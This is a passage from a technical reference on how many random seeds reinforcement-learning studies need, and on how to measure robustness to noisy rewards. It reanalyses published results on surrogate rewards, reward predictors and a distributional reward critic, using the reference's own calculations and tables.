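In the invented example, CVaR at 20% is the average of each arm's two lowest scores. It is 94 for the clean arm and 6.5 for the noisy arm.

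Chan and colleagues also apply CVaR within a single run. At each point in training, they calculate the drawdown, the drop from the highest score so far, and average the worst drops. This helps distinguish an agent that never learns, which has a low final score but little drawdown, from one that learns and then forgets, which has a large drawdown. Noise might cause either failure, and the remedies could differ, since saving earlier versions of an agent protects only against forgetting. Drawdown depends on how often the researcher evaluates the agent, so both arms need the same evaluation schedule.

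These measures can change the ranking of algorithms. With 30 runs on each of several simulated robots, SAC and TD3 had similar median performance, but SAC was more reliable on every measure during training. On 60 Atari games, Rainbow had higher median performance than IQN, another variant of deep Q-learning, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures. A robustness study that reports only typical performance could miss the same kind of difference between training with clean rewards and training with noisy ones. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) uses several of these measures to compare reward functions, which is close to the comparison a noise study needs.

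However, tail measures need many runs. Chan and colleagues had only five runs per Atari game, so the worst 20% on one game was a single run. With three seeds, CVaR is the lowest score, so it depends mostly on whether one of the runs happened to collapse. Pooling many tasks helps if collapses occur on most of them, but not if they are confined to one or two.

### Finding and fixing the cause of collapses

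A collapse is easier to study when it comes from a known fault in the algorithm. Bjorck and colleagues looked for the cause on the walking task, where 40 runs of their baseline agent averaged 769.1 with a standard deviation of 350.1. The runs would have roughly this mean and spread if about a quarter of them had ended about 820 points below the rest (this reference's own calculation).

They ruled out several explanations. Starting with a well-trained image-processing network did not reduce the variance much, and replacing some of a good agent's actions with random ones lowered its score only gradually, so the task itself was not unusually fragile. The problem was in the agent's output, which passes through a tanh function that squeezes any number into the range −1 to 1. When the input is far from zero, tanh is almost flat, so changing the network's weights hardly changes the action and the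 agent receives almost no learning signal. All runs seemed to start in this state. Most escaped, but some stayed stuck with actions near the limits throughout training.

The most effective single fix was rescaling the features entering the network's last layer to a fixed length. Combined with a penalty on extreme outputs and some extra training of the image features, it raised the average to 964.2 and cut the standard deviation to 6.2. By this reference's own calculation, the non-inferiority formula with a 10% margin then requires the minimum of two seeds per arm, down from 257.

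Two seeds would be enough only if noise did not bring the collapses back, which Bjorck and colleagues did not test. Their work suggests that a researcher could check this by recording the average size of the actions during training and seeing whether noisy runs get stuck near the limits more often than clean ones. The fix was also less effective on some other tasks. When the task was to turn an object with a simulated finger, the standard deviation fell only from 221.2 to 183.1. Most of the tasks with the largest remaining spread gave rewards only rarely.

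### Why significant results from few seeds are too large

Low power also distorts the results of studies that do find an effect. Suppose noise reduces performance on HalfCheetah by 10% and many researchers test this with five seeds per arm. The measured loss has a standard error of about 24.5 percentage points, so it typically has to reach 57% to be significant. Only about 6.5% of the studies get a significant result. Among these, the average size of the measured effect is about 53%, more than five times the true loss. In roughly one in six, noise appears to improve performance (this reference's own calculations). With 236 seeds per arm, the significant results would exaggerate the loss by only about 12%.

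If researchers publish significant losses as evidence of harm and nonsignificant ones as evidence of robustness, small studies will produce both greatly exaggerated estimates of harm and unsupported claims of robustness. The studies may seem to disagree about an algorithm even if the true loss is modest and the same in all of them.

Reports that noise improved performance need particular care, because researchers often notice the improvement only after testing several noise rates. Suppose noise has no effect and a study tests five rates on HalfCheetah with five seeds each. The best of the five noisy arms will score about 20% above the true clean average by chance alone (this reference's own calculation). A fair check is to train new agents in both the clean arm and the arm that seemed to improve, and to compare only the new runs.

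Noise could still help in some cases. On the walking task, Bjorck and colleagues' fixes raised the mean by 25%, probably mostly by preventing collapses. If reward noise got some agents out of the same stuck state, it could also produce a real gain. In that case, the clean arm would have more collapsed runs than the noisy arm, but successful runs would typically score about the same in both.

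## Surrogate rewards in Atari and classic control: three seeds, then fifty

In a paper released in 2018 and published in 2020, Wang and colleagues reported an apparent gain from noise of this kind. Some of their agents did better when trained on rewards that had been corrupted and then corrected than on the true reward. Their main claim, though, is that training on this corrected reward, the surrogate reward, beats training on the noisy one. They report in their abstract that PPO's average score on five Atari games improved by 84.6% at a noise rate of 0.1 and by 80.8% at 0.3.

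### Inverting the noise

The method starts from the confusion matrix C, with a row for each true reward level and a column for each observed one. With two levels, r₊ and r₋, and error rates e₊ and e₋, the agent trains on these values instead of the observed rewards:

observed r₊ becomes [(1 − e₋)r₊ − e₊r₋] / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

observed r₋ becomes [(1 − e₊)r₋ − e₋r₊] / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

Suppose the rewards are +1 and −1, and each is flipped 20% of the time. An observed +1 is replaced with (0.8 + 0.2)/0.6, or about 1.67, and an observed −1 with about −1.67. When the true reward is +1, the agent receives 1.67 80% of the time and −1.67 20% of the time, which averages to the true reward of 1. With more than two reward levels, requiring the average to equal the true reward gives one equation per level. The solution is R̂ = C⁻¹R, where R lists the true levels and R̂ their replacements.

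The correction restores the average by scaling up the rewards, which also scales up the errors. In the example, when the true reward is +1, the standard deviation rises from 0.8 for the noisy reward to 1.33 for the surrogate. Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with surrogate rewards still converges to the best policy, given unlimited data and suitable learning rates. But their bound on the amount of data needed grows with 1/(1 − e₊ − e₋)². This factor is 2.8 when 20% of rewards are flipped and 25 when 40% are. At 50% it is infinite, because the observed reward then carries no information about the true one.

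With equal error rates below 50%, the surrogate reward is the noisy reward rescaled, sometimes with a constant added. Most of the Atari games have rewards of 0 and 1 after preprocessing. If 10% of these rewards flip, the agent receives an average of 0.1 on every step where it doesn't score, which rewards it for prolonging the game. The correction turns an observed 1 into 1.125 and an observed 0 into −0.125, so those steps average zero.

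Above 50%, the correction matters much more. If 70% of rewards flip, a step with a point earns 0.3 on average and a step without one earns 0.7, so the agent should learn to avoid scoring. The correction turns an observed 1 into −0.75 and an observed 0 into 1.75, which makes scoring worthwhile again. (The figures in these examples are this reference's own calculations.)

All this requires knowing the error rates, which Wang and colleagues estimate during training when they are unknown. They record the noisy rewards for each combination of state and action, treat the most common one as true, and count how often the others occur. This works only if the true reward for a given state and action never varies. It should also fail when more than half of the rewards flip, because the most common reward is then the wrong one. For example, a true reward of 1 that flips 70% of the time produces the same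 data as a true reward of 0 that flips 30% of the time. Yet at a noise rate of 0.7, agents using estimated error rates scored about as well as agents given the true rates. The experiments therefore probably used information missing from the written procedure, such as the fact that most rewards were wrong.

### Three runs and no error bars

Wang and colleagues tested five learning algorithms on CartPole, two on Pendulum, and PPO on seven Atari games, five of which appear in their score table. They ran most settings three times, but their CartPole learning curves cover ten runs, with a band from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The CartPole score table seems to come from three runs, because almost all of its estimated-matrix scores also appear in another table whose caption lists three runs.

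None of the score tables includes a standard deviation, standard error or confidence interval. The next table gives the average Atari scores for agents trained on the noisy reward, the surrogate reward with the known matrix, and the surrogate reward with the estimated matrix, in that order.

| Game | ω = 0.1 | ω = 0.3 | ω = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,835.1 / 1,737.0 / 2,844.1 | 538.2 / 1,668.6 / 1,542.9 | 495.2 / 1,805.9 / 1,618.0 |
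| Carnival | 1,239.3 / 3,966.8 / 5,515.0 | 919.9 / 4,220.1 / 4,094.3 | 380.3 / 4,088.9 / 4,529.2 |
| Phoenix | 4,609.0 / 7,586.4 / 5,668.8 | 2,600.3 / 4,171.6 / 2,589.1 | 126.5 / 4,970.4 / 2,792.1 |
| MsPacman | 1,709.1 / 2,547.3 / 2,294.5 | 1,109.6 / 1,470.3 / 1,591.2 | 491.6 / 1,447.8 / 1,916.7 |
| Seaquest | 849.2 / 1,610.6 / 2,333.9 | 408.7 / 727.8 / 262.4 | 0.0 / 492.5 / 328.5 |
| Sum | 10,241.7 / 17,448.1 / 18,656.3 | 5,576.7 / 12,258.4 / 10,079.9 | 1,493.6 / 12,805.5 / 11,184.5 |

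(The sums are this reference's own calculation.)

The table has no row for clean reward, so it can't show how much of the damage the correction repairs.

### What the 84.6% and 80.8% measure

Five of the six printed headline gains match, to within rounding, the ratio of raw scores summed over the five games, not the average of the gains on each game. The sixth is printed as 84.6% but comes out at 82.2%. A score about 250 points higher somewhere in that row would account for the difference, so there may be a misprint. All figures below except the last row are this reference's calculations from the scores above.

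| Gain over noisy reward | Known, 0.1 | Estimated, 0.1 | Known, 0.3 | Estimated, 0.3 | Known, 0.7 | Estimated, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | −5% | 55% | 210% | 187% | 265% | 227% |
| Carnival | 220% | 345% | 359% | 345% | 975% | 1,091% |
| Phoenix | 65% | 23% | 60% | 0% | 3,829% | 2,107% |
| MsPacman | 49% | 34% | 33% | 43% | 195% | 290% |
| Seaquest | 90% | 175% | 78% | −36% | from zero | from zero |
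| Median game | 65% | 55% | 78% | 43% | 975% | 1,091% |
| Summed scores | 70.4% | 82.2% | 119.8% | 80.8% | 757.4% | 648.8% |
| Printed gain | 70.4% | 84.6% | 119.8% | 80.8% | 757.4% | 648.9% |

Adding raw scores gives the most weight to games that award many points. Carnival and Phoenix together account for 63% to 79% of the total gain in every column. The 80.8% depends especially on Carnival. Without that game it falls to 29%, and two of the remaining four games show no gain or a loss. The median gains of 55% and 43% describe a typical game better, but they still come from three runs per arm.

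Wang and colleagues also gave different figures for the two headline gains, 67.5% and 46.7%, in an earlier version of the abstract. New runs, a different way of averaging or both could explain the change, and without error bars a reader can't tell whether it is larger than seed variance would produce.

### Which differences three seeds can support

With three runs per arm, a gap on one game must exceed 2.27 standard deviations to be significant in a t-test, and no gap can be significant in an exact test. The standard deviations are unknown, so the next table shows how small they would have to be for the estimated-matrix agents' gaps to be significant in the t-test. The table expresses them as a percentage of the two arms' average score (this reference's own calculation).

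| Game | Gap at ω = 0.1 | Significant if standard deviation is below | Gap at ω = 0.7 | Significant if standard deviation is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,009 | 19% | 1,123 | 47% |
| Carnival | 4,276 | 56% | 4,149 | 75% |
| Phoenix | 1,060 | 9% | 2,666 | 81% |
| MsPacman | 585 | 13% | 1,425 | 52% |
| Seaquest | 1,485 | 41% | 329 | 88% |

For comparison, PPO's standard deviation on the three simulated robots was 20% to 39% of the mean, and varying only the initial weights on Breakout gave 44%. If the spread here was similar, the gaps on Alien, Phoenix and MsPacman at a noise rate of 0.1 would not be significant, though Carnival's probably would be. The estimated-matrix agents scored higher than the uncorrected ones on all five games at that rate, which suggests some benefit on average. But if the correction had no effect, all five differences would still have the same sign by chance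 one time in 16, and the known-matrix agents did slightly worse than the uncorrected ones on Alien.

The evidence at 0.7 is much stronger. Both versions of the correction beat the noisy reward on all five games, by factors of about three to 39 where a ratio can be computed. If no noisy run outscored any corrected run on the same game, an exact test that shuffles labels within games would give a p-value below one in a million. Wang and colleagues don't list individual runs, so we can't check this assumption, but the size of the gaps makes it plausible. The theory also predicts the result, since most rewards were wrong. The uncorrected agents averaged exactly zero on Seaquest, as one would expect if they had learned to avoid scoring.

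CartPole shows the same contrast. At a noise rate of 0.7, the five algorithms scored between 11.8 and 56.6 without correction and between 87.1 and 195.2 with the known matrix. At 0.1, the known matrix helped three algorithms and hurt two, changing scores by −6.4 to +12.8 points.

Wang and colleagues also tried averaging recent values of the noisy reward without correcting it. At a noise level of 0.7, four of the five algorithms scored below 20 points. Averaging reduces random error but can't fix a reward that favors the wrong behavior, so this result supports their explanation of why the correction works.

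Their further claim that smoothing improves the surrogate reward has weaker support. Smoothing raised 11 of 15 CartPole scores, but the median change was only 0.9 points, and 15 fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly about 12% of the time (this reference's own calculation).

### When an estimated matrix beats the true one

Agents that estimated the confusion matrix sometimes outscored agents given the true one. At a noise rate of 0.1, they scored 64% higher on Alien, 39% higher on Carnival and 45% higher on Seaquest. Wang and colleagues suggest that adding noise and then removing its bias makes agents explore more, and that this may explain both the higher scores and why surrogate rewards sometimes beat true rewards.

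The estimated matrix's advantage did not recur under similar conditions. At a noise rate of 0.3, it did worse than the known matrix on all three of those games, and on Seaquest it went from 45% better to 64% worse. Random errors in the reward can keep an agent from settling too early, and by trying more actions it may find a better strategy. But a real benefit from exploration should recur under similar conditions.

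Across all the CartPole, Pendulum and Atari scores that allow the comparison, the estimated matrix scored higher 14 times, the known matrix 19 times, and they tied once (this reference's own count). That is about what chance would produce if the two were equally good. Scores for the same method also moved erratically with the noise rate. Q-learning with the known matrix averaged 165.8 on CartPole at a noise rate of 0.1, 149.3 at 0.3 and 177.6 at 0.7, although the variance of the surrogate reward rises steadily with the noise rate. Exploration might explain the high score at 0.7 but not the dip at 0.3, while seed variance could explain both.

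A direct test would compare how many different states agents visit when given the true matrix and when given a deliberately inaccurate one, using enough new seeds to detect a modest difference. Errors in the estimated matrix could also have a simpler effect than changing exploration. If the estimate understates the noise, the correction stretches the rewards less, which leaves some bias but adds less variance.

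### The retest on CartPole and Pendulum

Chen and colleagues tested both versions of the surrogate reward with 50 seeds per setting, as baselines for their new method. They used deep Q-learning (DQN) on CartPole and DDPG on Pendulum. Each difference in the next table is the known-matrix version's score minus the uncorrected algorithm's score, so a positive difference favours the correction. The differences, their standard errors and the t-values are this reference's own calculations.

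| Task | Noise rate (ω) | Uncorrected | Known matrix | Difference | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.1 | 394 ± 26 | 264 ± 26 | −130 ± 37 | −3.5 |
| CartPole | 0.2 | 313 ± 24 | 382 ± 11 | +69 ± 26 | +2.6 |
| CartPole | 0.3 | 278 ± 26 | 352 ± 26 | +74 ± 37 | +2.0 |
| CartPole | 0.4 | 252 ± 24 | 228 ± 26 | −24 ± 35 | −0.7 |
| Pendulum | 0.3 | −157.0 ± 3.5 | −147.3 ± 2.8 | +9.7 ± 4.5 | +2.2 |
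| Pendulum | 0.5 | −166.4 ± 7.6 | −188.4 ± 17.0 | −22.0 ± 18.6 | −1.2 |
| Pendulum | 0.7 | −322.8 ± 34.4 | −291.2 ± 31.5 | +31.6 ± 46.6 | +0.7 |
| Pendulum | 0.9 | −786.0 ± 62.8 | −1,192.2 ± 43.5 | −406.2 ± 76.4 | −5.3 |

(The figures after ± are standard errors.)

The correction did clearly worse than no correction on CartPole at 0.1 and on Pendulum at 0.9. It did better on CartPole at 0.2, but only the two negative differences reach the t-value of about 2.8 required by a Bonferroni adjustment for eight comparisons.

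The version with an estimated matrix showed no reliable effect in either direction:

| Noise rate | CartPole: estimated matrix minus uncorrected | Noise rate | Pendulum: estimated matrix minus uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −54 ± 37 | 0.3 | +3.0 ± 4.8 |
| 0.2 | +51 ± 34 | 0.5 | −1.4 ± 13.6 |
| 0.3 | +46 ± 38 | 0.7 | −25.0 ± 50.6 |
| 0.4 | 0 ± 37 | 0.9 | −156.9 ± 82.0 |

(Again this reference's own calculation, from the scores and standard errors that Chen and colleagues report.)

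A sizeable effect is still possible, because the 95% interval on CartPole at 0.1 runs from a loss of about 127 points to a gain of about 19.

A study with three seeds per arm would probably have missed even the 130-point loss on CartPole. The standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 184 points across single runs, so such a study would have detected the loss only about 11% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take about 33 seeds per arm (this reference's own calculations).

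### Different tasks under the same names

The retest is not an exact replication, and some of its differences from the original experiments affect what it can contradict.

| Setting | Wang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole episode limit | 200 steps | 500 steps (CartPole-v1) |
| CartPole training | 10,000 steps | 50,000 steps |
| CartPole noise rates | 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 |
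| DDPG learning rate on Pendulum | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| Pendulum noise for DDPG scores | each level moves to one other level | rewards move to other intervals at random |
| Pendulum noise rates | 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 |

(The original noise rates include those shown only as learning curves. Both studies trained on Pendulum for 150,000 steps and divided its rewards into 17 intervals.)

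The CartPole retest goes only up to a noise rate of 0.4, below the rate at which the correction should help most. At 0.4, keeping the pole up still earns 0.2 per step on average, so the noisy reward favours the right behaviour. The retest therefore doesn't address the large gains that Wang and colleagues found at 0.7. It does cast doubt on the small gains they reported at low noise rates, such as the rise in DQN's score from 187.2 to the maximum of 200 when using the known matrix at 0.1.

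Both studies tested a noise rate of 0.7 on Pendulum, but with very different noise. In the original DDPG experiment, 70% of the rewards at a given level could all change to the same wrong level, which can scramble the ranking of good and bad actions. DDPG scored −8.76 without correction and −1.09 with it. If these scores are per-step averages, as their size suggests, the uncorrected score is about −1,750 per 200-step episode, far below the −322.8 in the retest.

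In the retest, the rewards that noise moved were spread over 16 other intervals. If they spread evenly, the true interval remains the most common even at a noise rate of 0.9, and better actions still earn more on average. The correction then has little bias to remove, but it multiplies the differences between rewards by 3.9 at a noise rate of 0.7 and by 23 at 0.9 (this reference's own calculation). This stretching could explain the clear loss at 0.9. If the estimated matrix understated the noise, it could also explain why that matrix beat the known one by 249 points at 0.9, with a standard error of 68.

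The loss on CartPole at 0.1 is harder to explain. The correction is mild at that rate, turning an observed +1 into about 1.22 and leaving −1 unchanged. Yet the known-matrix agents scored 118 points less than at 0.2, with a standard error of only 28. Seed variance is unlikely to explain so large a gap, but running 50 seeds does not correct for an unsuitable setting that affects every run. Chen and colleagues note that surrogate rewards need an extra rescaling factor, that this factor strongly affects performance, and that nobody can tune it without access to the true reward. They used Wang and colleagues' values on both tasks, although their CartPole agents had a different learning rate, a different exploration schedule and longer episodes. They set the factor to 1 in their tests on simulated robots, where results also varied widely.

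Another arm could separate the effect of scale from the effect of removing bias. In it, DQN would train on the noisy reward multiplied by a constant to match the spread of the surrogate reward. If DQN also did badly there at a noise rate of 0.1, the scale of the rewards would be the likely cause. Repeating the comparison at a noise rate of 0.7 would test the original study's strongest result with enough seeds to measure the size of the effect.

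## Reward estimators in simulated robots: twenty and fifty seeds

The surrogate reward corrects each observed reward using only that reward's value. An agent that has often been in similar situations can also compare the rewards it received there. To use this information, Romoff and colleagues train a neural network to predict the reward and have the agent learn from the predictions.

### Learning from predicted rewards

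The predictor takes the state, the action and the next state as input. Training minimises the squared difference between its prediction and the noisy reward. The average minimises this difference, so with enough data the output approaches the average noisy reward for each combination of inputs. The agent then uses the prediction instead of the observed reward to update its value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a state.

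The update moves the value of a state toward the target r + γV(s′), where r is the reward, V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Romoff and colleagues show that replacing r with the average of N independent rewards for the same situation lowers the variance of this target by

(1 − 1/N) × [var(r) + 2 cov(r, γV(s′))]

Using an estimated reward in place of the observed one reduces variance unless reward and next value are strongly negatively correlated. Averaging 16 observations of the same state, for example, shrinks noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.1. A simulated robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the network averages over similar states and makes errors of its own. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.4, the mean squared error was 0.16 for the noisy reward and between 0.006 and 0.028 for the predictions. With σ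 = 0.1, the predictions had larger errors than the noisy reward on three of the four robots.

Romoff and colleagues tested the predictor with PPO on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Reacher, using ten seeds and a million training steps. They added Gaussian noise to the rewards, replaced 10% to 40% of them with uniform draws, or set 60% to 95% of them to zero. They compared the predictor with plain PPO and with a PPO agent that had to predict rewards as a side task but did not learn from the predictions. Their score tables give averages without standard deviations.

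### A gain of 2,044%

Averaged over the four robots, the reported gain is 176% at the highest level of Gaussian noise and 557% at the highest level of uniform noise. The formula for the gain is

(predictor's score − better baseline's score) / |better baseline's score − random policy's score|

The percentage gain becomes unstable when noise reduces the baseline to the level of random behaviour. On HalfCheetah with 40% uniform noise, the predictor scored 368, the better baseline −305 and a random policy −272. Dividing the 673-point improvement by the 33-point gap between the baseline and the random policy gives a gain of 2,044%. The gain would have been 855% if the baseline had scored 100 points more, and 582% if it had scored 100 points less. Without HalfCheetah, the average gain at this noise level falls from 557% to 62% (this reference's own calculations).

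The same thing happened in the paper's three-seed Atari experiments. On Pong, where the worst possible score is −21, the predictor raised the score from −20.4 to −15.1 at σ = 0.3. Measured relative to random play, which scores −20.7, this is a gain of 1,883%.

The share of clean performance that each method keeps is a steadier measure. The next table gives this share for σ = 0.4, relative to PPO with clean reward, with scores measured above random play as in the Atari formula. The last two columns are this reference's own calculation.

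| Task | Random | PPO, clean | PPO, noisy | Predictor, noisy | Kept by PPO | Kept by predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −272 | 1,392 | −131 | 563 | 8% | 50% |
| Hopper | 17 | 1,855 | 844 | 1,580 | 45% | 85% |
| Walker2d | 1.5 | 2,341 | 400 | 1,000 | 17% | 43% |
| Reacher | −43.1 | −6.5 | −29.1 | −25.7 | 38% | 48% |

With ten seeds per arm, a gap is significant if it exceeds 0.94 standard deviations. If the standard deviations were the same as in the 50-seed experiments used earlier to plan seed counts (982 points on HalfCheetah, 540 on Hopper and 508 on Walker2d), the gaps between the predictor and PPO would be significant on Hopper and Walker2d but not on HalfCheetah.

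The consistency of the results is more convincing than any one gap. The predictor beat the better baseline in all 32 settings with Gaussian or uniform noise. If each setting were a fair coin flip, the predictor would win all 32 about once in four billion experiments. Romoff and colleagues also tried a predictor that sees only the state and action, and it did better in 10 of the 16 Gaussian settings. They therefore did not pick the most favorable version for their main table.

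When noise deleted rewards instead, the predictor won in only 11 of 20 settings. It won all five on Walker2d and lost four of five on Reacher, so its value may depend on the task.

With clean reward, the predictor scored 2% to 13% below the better baseline on all four robots. Part of this apparent shortfall comes from comparing it with the better of two baselines. If the baselines were equally good, the higher of their ten-seed averages would exceed their true mean by about 0.18 standard deviations, or 4% to 7% of the score with the spreads above (this reference's own calculation). Under noise, the same choice makes the comparison harder for the predictor, so its 32 wins are stronger evidence.

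### Choosing the most common reward

Average reward is misleading if noise changes which behaviour earns the most on average. The distributional reward critic, which Chen and colleagues first released in January 2024 and published in April 2025, estimates the most common reward instead.

1. Divide the range of possible rewards into intervals of equal width.
2. Train a network to predict, from the state and action, how likely the noisy reward is to fall into each interval.
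3. Take the most likely interval as the true one.
4. Shift the observed reward by the distance between its own interval and the predicted one.

Suppose the intervals are one point wide and the true reward is 4.3. Noise moves it down three intervals, so the agent observes 1.3. If the critic correctly predicts that the true reward is between 4 and 5, it adds three points to the observed reward and recovers 4.3 exactly.

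The method assumes that the true interval is the most common one for every state and action. This can hold even when most rewards are wrong. With six intervals and a noise rate of 0.7, 30% of rewards stay in the true interval, and each of the other five intervals receives 14% if the moved rewards spread evenly.

Averaging still partly works in this example, because the average noisy reward rises with the true reward. However, the noise shrinks differences between rewards to 16% of their original size and adds a constant (this reference's own calculation). The constant matters on Hopper and Walker2d, where an episode ends when the robot falls. A positive constant rewards the agent for staying upright, whether or not it moves forward.

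A more general version of the critic can be used when the intervals are unknown. It trains several networks with different numbers of intervals and compares their cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error. In theory, this error rises with the number of intervals until that number matches the noise, then levels off. A vote among the networks determines where that happens. This version estimates the range of rewards from the 5th and 95th percentiles of those observed so far.

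The main experiment uses the same four robots as Romoff and colleagues. It tests each robot with 6, 10 or 16 intervals and noise rates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, which gives 48 settings with 50 seeds each. A second experiment uses continuous noise, such as Gaussian noise, with 20 seeds.

### Winning or tying in 44 of 48 settings

Chen and colleagues report that their method wins or ties in 44 of the 48 settings, against 11 for the best baseline. This reference's recount of their score table gives 44 for the general critic and 45 for the version that is given the intervals. A method counts as tied if it scores at least 95% of the best score, so the standard errors don't affect the count.

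On HalfCheetah with six intervals and a noise rate of 0.1, 5% of PPO's score is 127 points, which is less than the score's standard error of 138.9. Even with 50 seeds, differences of this size mostly reflect seed variance.

The next table shows how the rule applies when a method is compared with a single rival. It uses PPO's averages and standard errors at this noise level for both methods. The last two columns give the lead needed for significance in a single test and after a Bonferroni correction for 48 tests (all are this reference's own calculations).

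| Task | An equally good method wins or ties | A method 10% worse wins or ties | Lead needed, one test | Lead needed, 48 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 75% | 25% | 15% | 26% |
| Hopper | 90% | 10% | 8% | 14% |
| Walker2d | 84% | 16% | 10% | 17% |

A method no better than its only rival could therefore win or tie in 36 to 43 of 48 settings, so a count of 44 is weak evidence by itself. The gap between 44 and the best baseline's count of 11 is stronger evidence, because an equally good rival would have a similar count.

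The two counts add up to 55, so both methods must have been within 5% of the best score in at least seven settings. Only the critic was that close in 33 to 37 settings, and only the baseline was in at most four. If the methods were equally good and the settings independent, even a split of 37 to 4 would occur by chance less than once in a million experiments.

Some individual settings also show a clear difference. On HalfCheetah with 16 intervals and a noise rate of 0.7, PPO averaged 165 with a standard error of 63, and the critic averaged 2,054 with a standard error of 133. The difference is 1,889 points with a standard error of 147, which gives a t of about 12.8 and remains significant after any reasonable correction for multiple comparisons. With five seeds per arm, a test would have detected a difference this large about nine times in ten (this reference's own calculation).

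How strict the correction for multiple tests should be depends on the claim. If the methods did not differ, 48 tests would produce an average of 2.4 significant results at the 5% level. A claim that the critic helps in one particular setting, such as Walker2d with ten intervals and a noise rate of 0.3, should therefore be corrected for the choice among 48 settings. The claim that the critic usually helps concerns all 48 settings together, so two or three false positives would hardly affect it.

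However, the 48 settings share four robots and one implementation of PPO, so they are not 48 separate tasks. Using new seeds in each setting makes chance errors partly cancel out, but it doesn't add robots. In a two-sided sign test that treats each robot as one observation, the p-value would be 0.125 even if all four robots favoured the critic. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence about these robots than about robot control in general.

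Defining ties by percentage also works badly on Reacher, where scores are negative. When the best score is −5.5, a tie requires a gap of less than 0.3 points, but PPO's standard error there was at least 0.8 points. A fairer count would use an interval for each difference to classify settings as wins, losses or undecided. Many of the ties and some of the narrow wins would probably become undecided.

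### Ten seeds in the earlier version

*The Distributional Reward Critic Architecture for Perturbed-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2024), an earlier version of the same study, shows how misleading small standard errors can be. Chen, Zhu and Perrault trained ten seeds per setting and tested each agent on 20 episodes. They reported that the general critic won or tied in 33 of 48 settings, against 12 for the runner-up.

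With six intervals and a noise rate of 0.7 on HalfCheetah, PPO's standard error was 28.6 in this earlier version and 123.6 in the published one. It quadrupled, although going from ten seeds to 50 should have cut it by more than half. This is most likely because the earlier figures treated all 200 test episodes as independent, when they came from only ten trained agents. Changes to the training setup could also have contributed, since PPO's average on Walker2d at a noise rate of 0.1 rose from 1,143 to 1,973 between the versions.

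All the CartPole averages for DQN and the surrogate rewards are identical in the two versions, even though the stated number of seeds differs. Most of the standard errors doubled, as they would if the divisor were √50 instead of √200. The published CartPole figures may therefore come from the original ten seeds, in which case the apparent harm from the surrogate reward at a noise rate of 0.1 is less certain than its standard error implies.

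The earlier HalfCheetah scores for six intervals also show what a chance win can look like.

| Noise rate (ω) | Average predictor | General critic | Critic told the intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,674.5 | 1,840.8 | 679.4 |
| 0.3 | 1,424.7 | 1,201.6 | 689.1 |
| 0.5 | 990.8 | 1,321.4 | 692.2 |
| 0.7 | 595.5 | 1,064.1 | 1,069.2 |

At a noise rate of 0.1, the general critic leads the average predictor (Romoff and colleagues' method) by 166 points, or about 10%, which counts as a win. At 0.3, it trails by 223 points. If single runs had a standard deviation of 39% of the mean, as PPO did in the 50-seed experiment, the first difference would have a standard error of about 306 points (this reference's own calculation). Neither result would then be much evidence of which method is better at low noise. The critic's leads at 0.5 and 0.7 fit the published pattern, in which its advantage is clearest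 at high noise.

### Does PPO tolerate Gaussian noise?

Gaussian noise should be among the easiest kinds to tolerate because it leaves the average reward unchanged and partly cancels out over an episode. With σ = 2, the noise in the total reward over 1,000 steps has a standard deviation of 2 × √1,000, or about 63 points, while a good HalfCheetah agent scores 2,000 or more. PPO may still learn less well with this noise than without it, because it learns from shorter stretches of experience, in which less of the noise cancels.

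Chen and colleagues found that, over 20 seeds, PPO averaged 3,097 on HalfCheetah with σ = 1 (standard error 253) and 2,453 with σ = 2 (standard error 217). The next calculation is this report's own.

- The measured loss is 3,097 − 2,453 = 644 points, or 21%.
- Its standard error is √(253² + 217²), or about 333 points.
- The 95% interval extends 2.03 standard errors either way, from a gain of 31 points to a loss of 1,319.

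The interval runs from about zero to a loss of 43% of the score at σ = 1. It does not establish harm, because it includes zero (t = 1.93, p = 0.06), and it does not establish robustness at any margin below about 40%. Describing these results as either "no significant loss" or "a 21% drop" would be accurate but misleading.

If the true loss is 21%, detecting it with 80% power takes about 44 seeds per arm. If the extra noise does no harm, showing this with a 10% margin takes about 145. Even then, the comparison would measure only the effect of raising σ from 1 to 2, not the loss already caused by the first unit of noise.

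At σ = 2, neither the average predictor nor the critic is distinguishable from PPO on HalfCheetah. But if an estimator's runs varied as much as PPO's, its average score would have to differ from PPO's by about 620 points, or 25%, to be significant. Even recovering the whole apparent loss of 644 points would barely be significant, so 20 seeds are too few to tell whether the estimators recover any of that loss.

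Romoff and colleagues' results seem to contradict the idea that PPO tolerates Gaussian noise. Its score on HalfCheetah fell by 1,524 points, from 1,392 without noise to −132 at σ = 0.4. With ten seeds, that drop would be significant unless single runs had a standard deviation above about 1,600 points, which is more than the clean score.

The two studies probably measure σ on different scales. When Romoff and colleagues replaced 40% of HalfCheetah rewards with uniform draws between −1 and 1, the mean squared change was 0.134. If r² is the average squared true reward, the expected change is

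0.4 × (1/3 + r²)

so r² can be at most about 0.003, and the typical reward at most about 0.05. But an agent that scores 1,000 points in 1,000 steps earns an average of 1 per step. The simplest explanation is that the software rescaled the rewards before adding the noise. If so, σ = 0.4 was at least seven times the typical reward. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, an agent scoring 3,097 earned about 3 per step, so σ = 2 was only about two thirds of the average reward, assuming that they added noise to the original rewards (this reference's own calculations).

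PPO can therefore fail at σ = 0.4 in one study and perform well at σ = 2 in another. A claim that it tolerates Gaussian noise needs to include both the number of seeds and the size of the noise relative to the rewards.

### What more seeds cannot repair

More seeds reduce random error but don't make a comparison fair. For example, Chen and colleagues used the surrogate reward of Wang and colleagues as a baseline on the four robots and left its scale factor at 1.

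The calculation behind the correction suggests that this was an unlucky choice. If the rewards that noise moves spread evenly over the other intervals, noise shrinks the average difference between rewards by the factor

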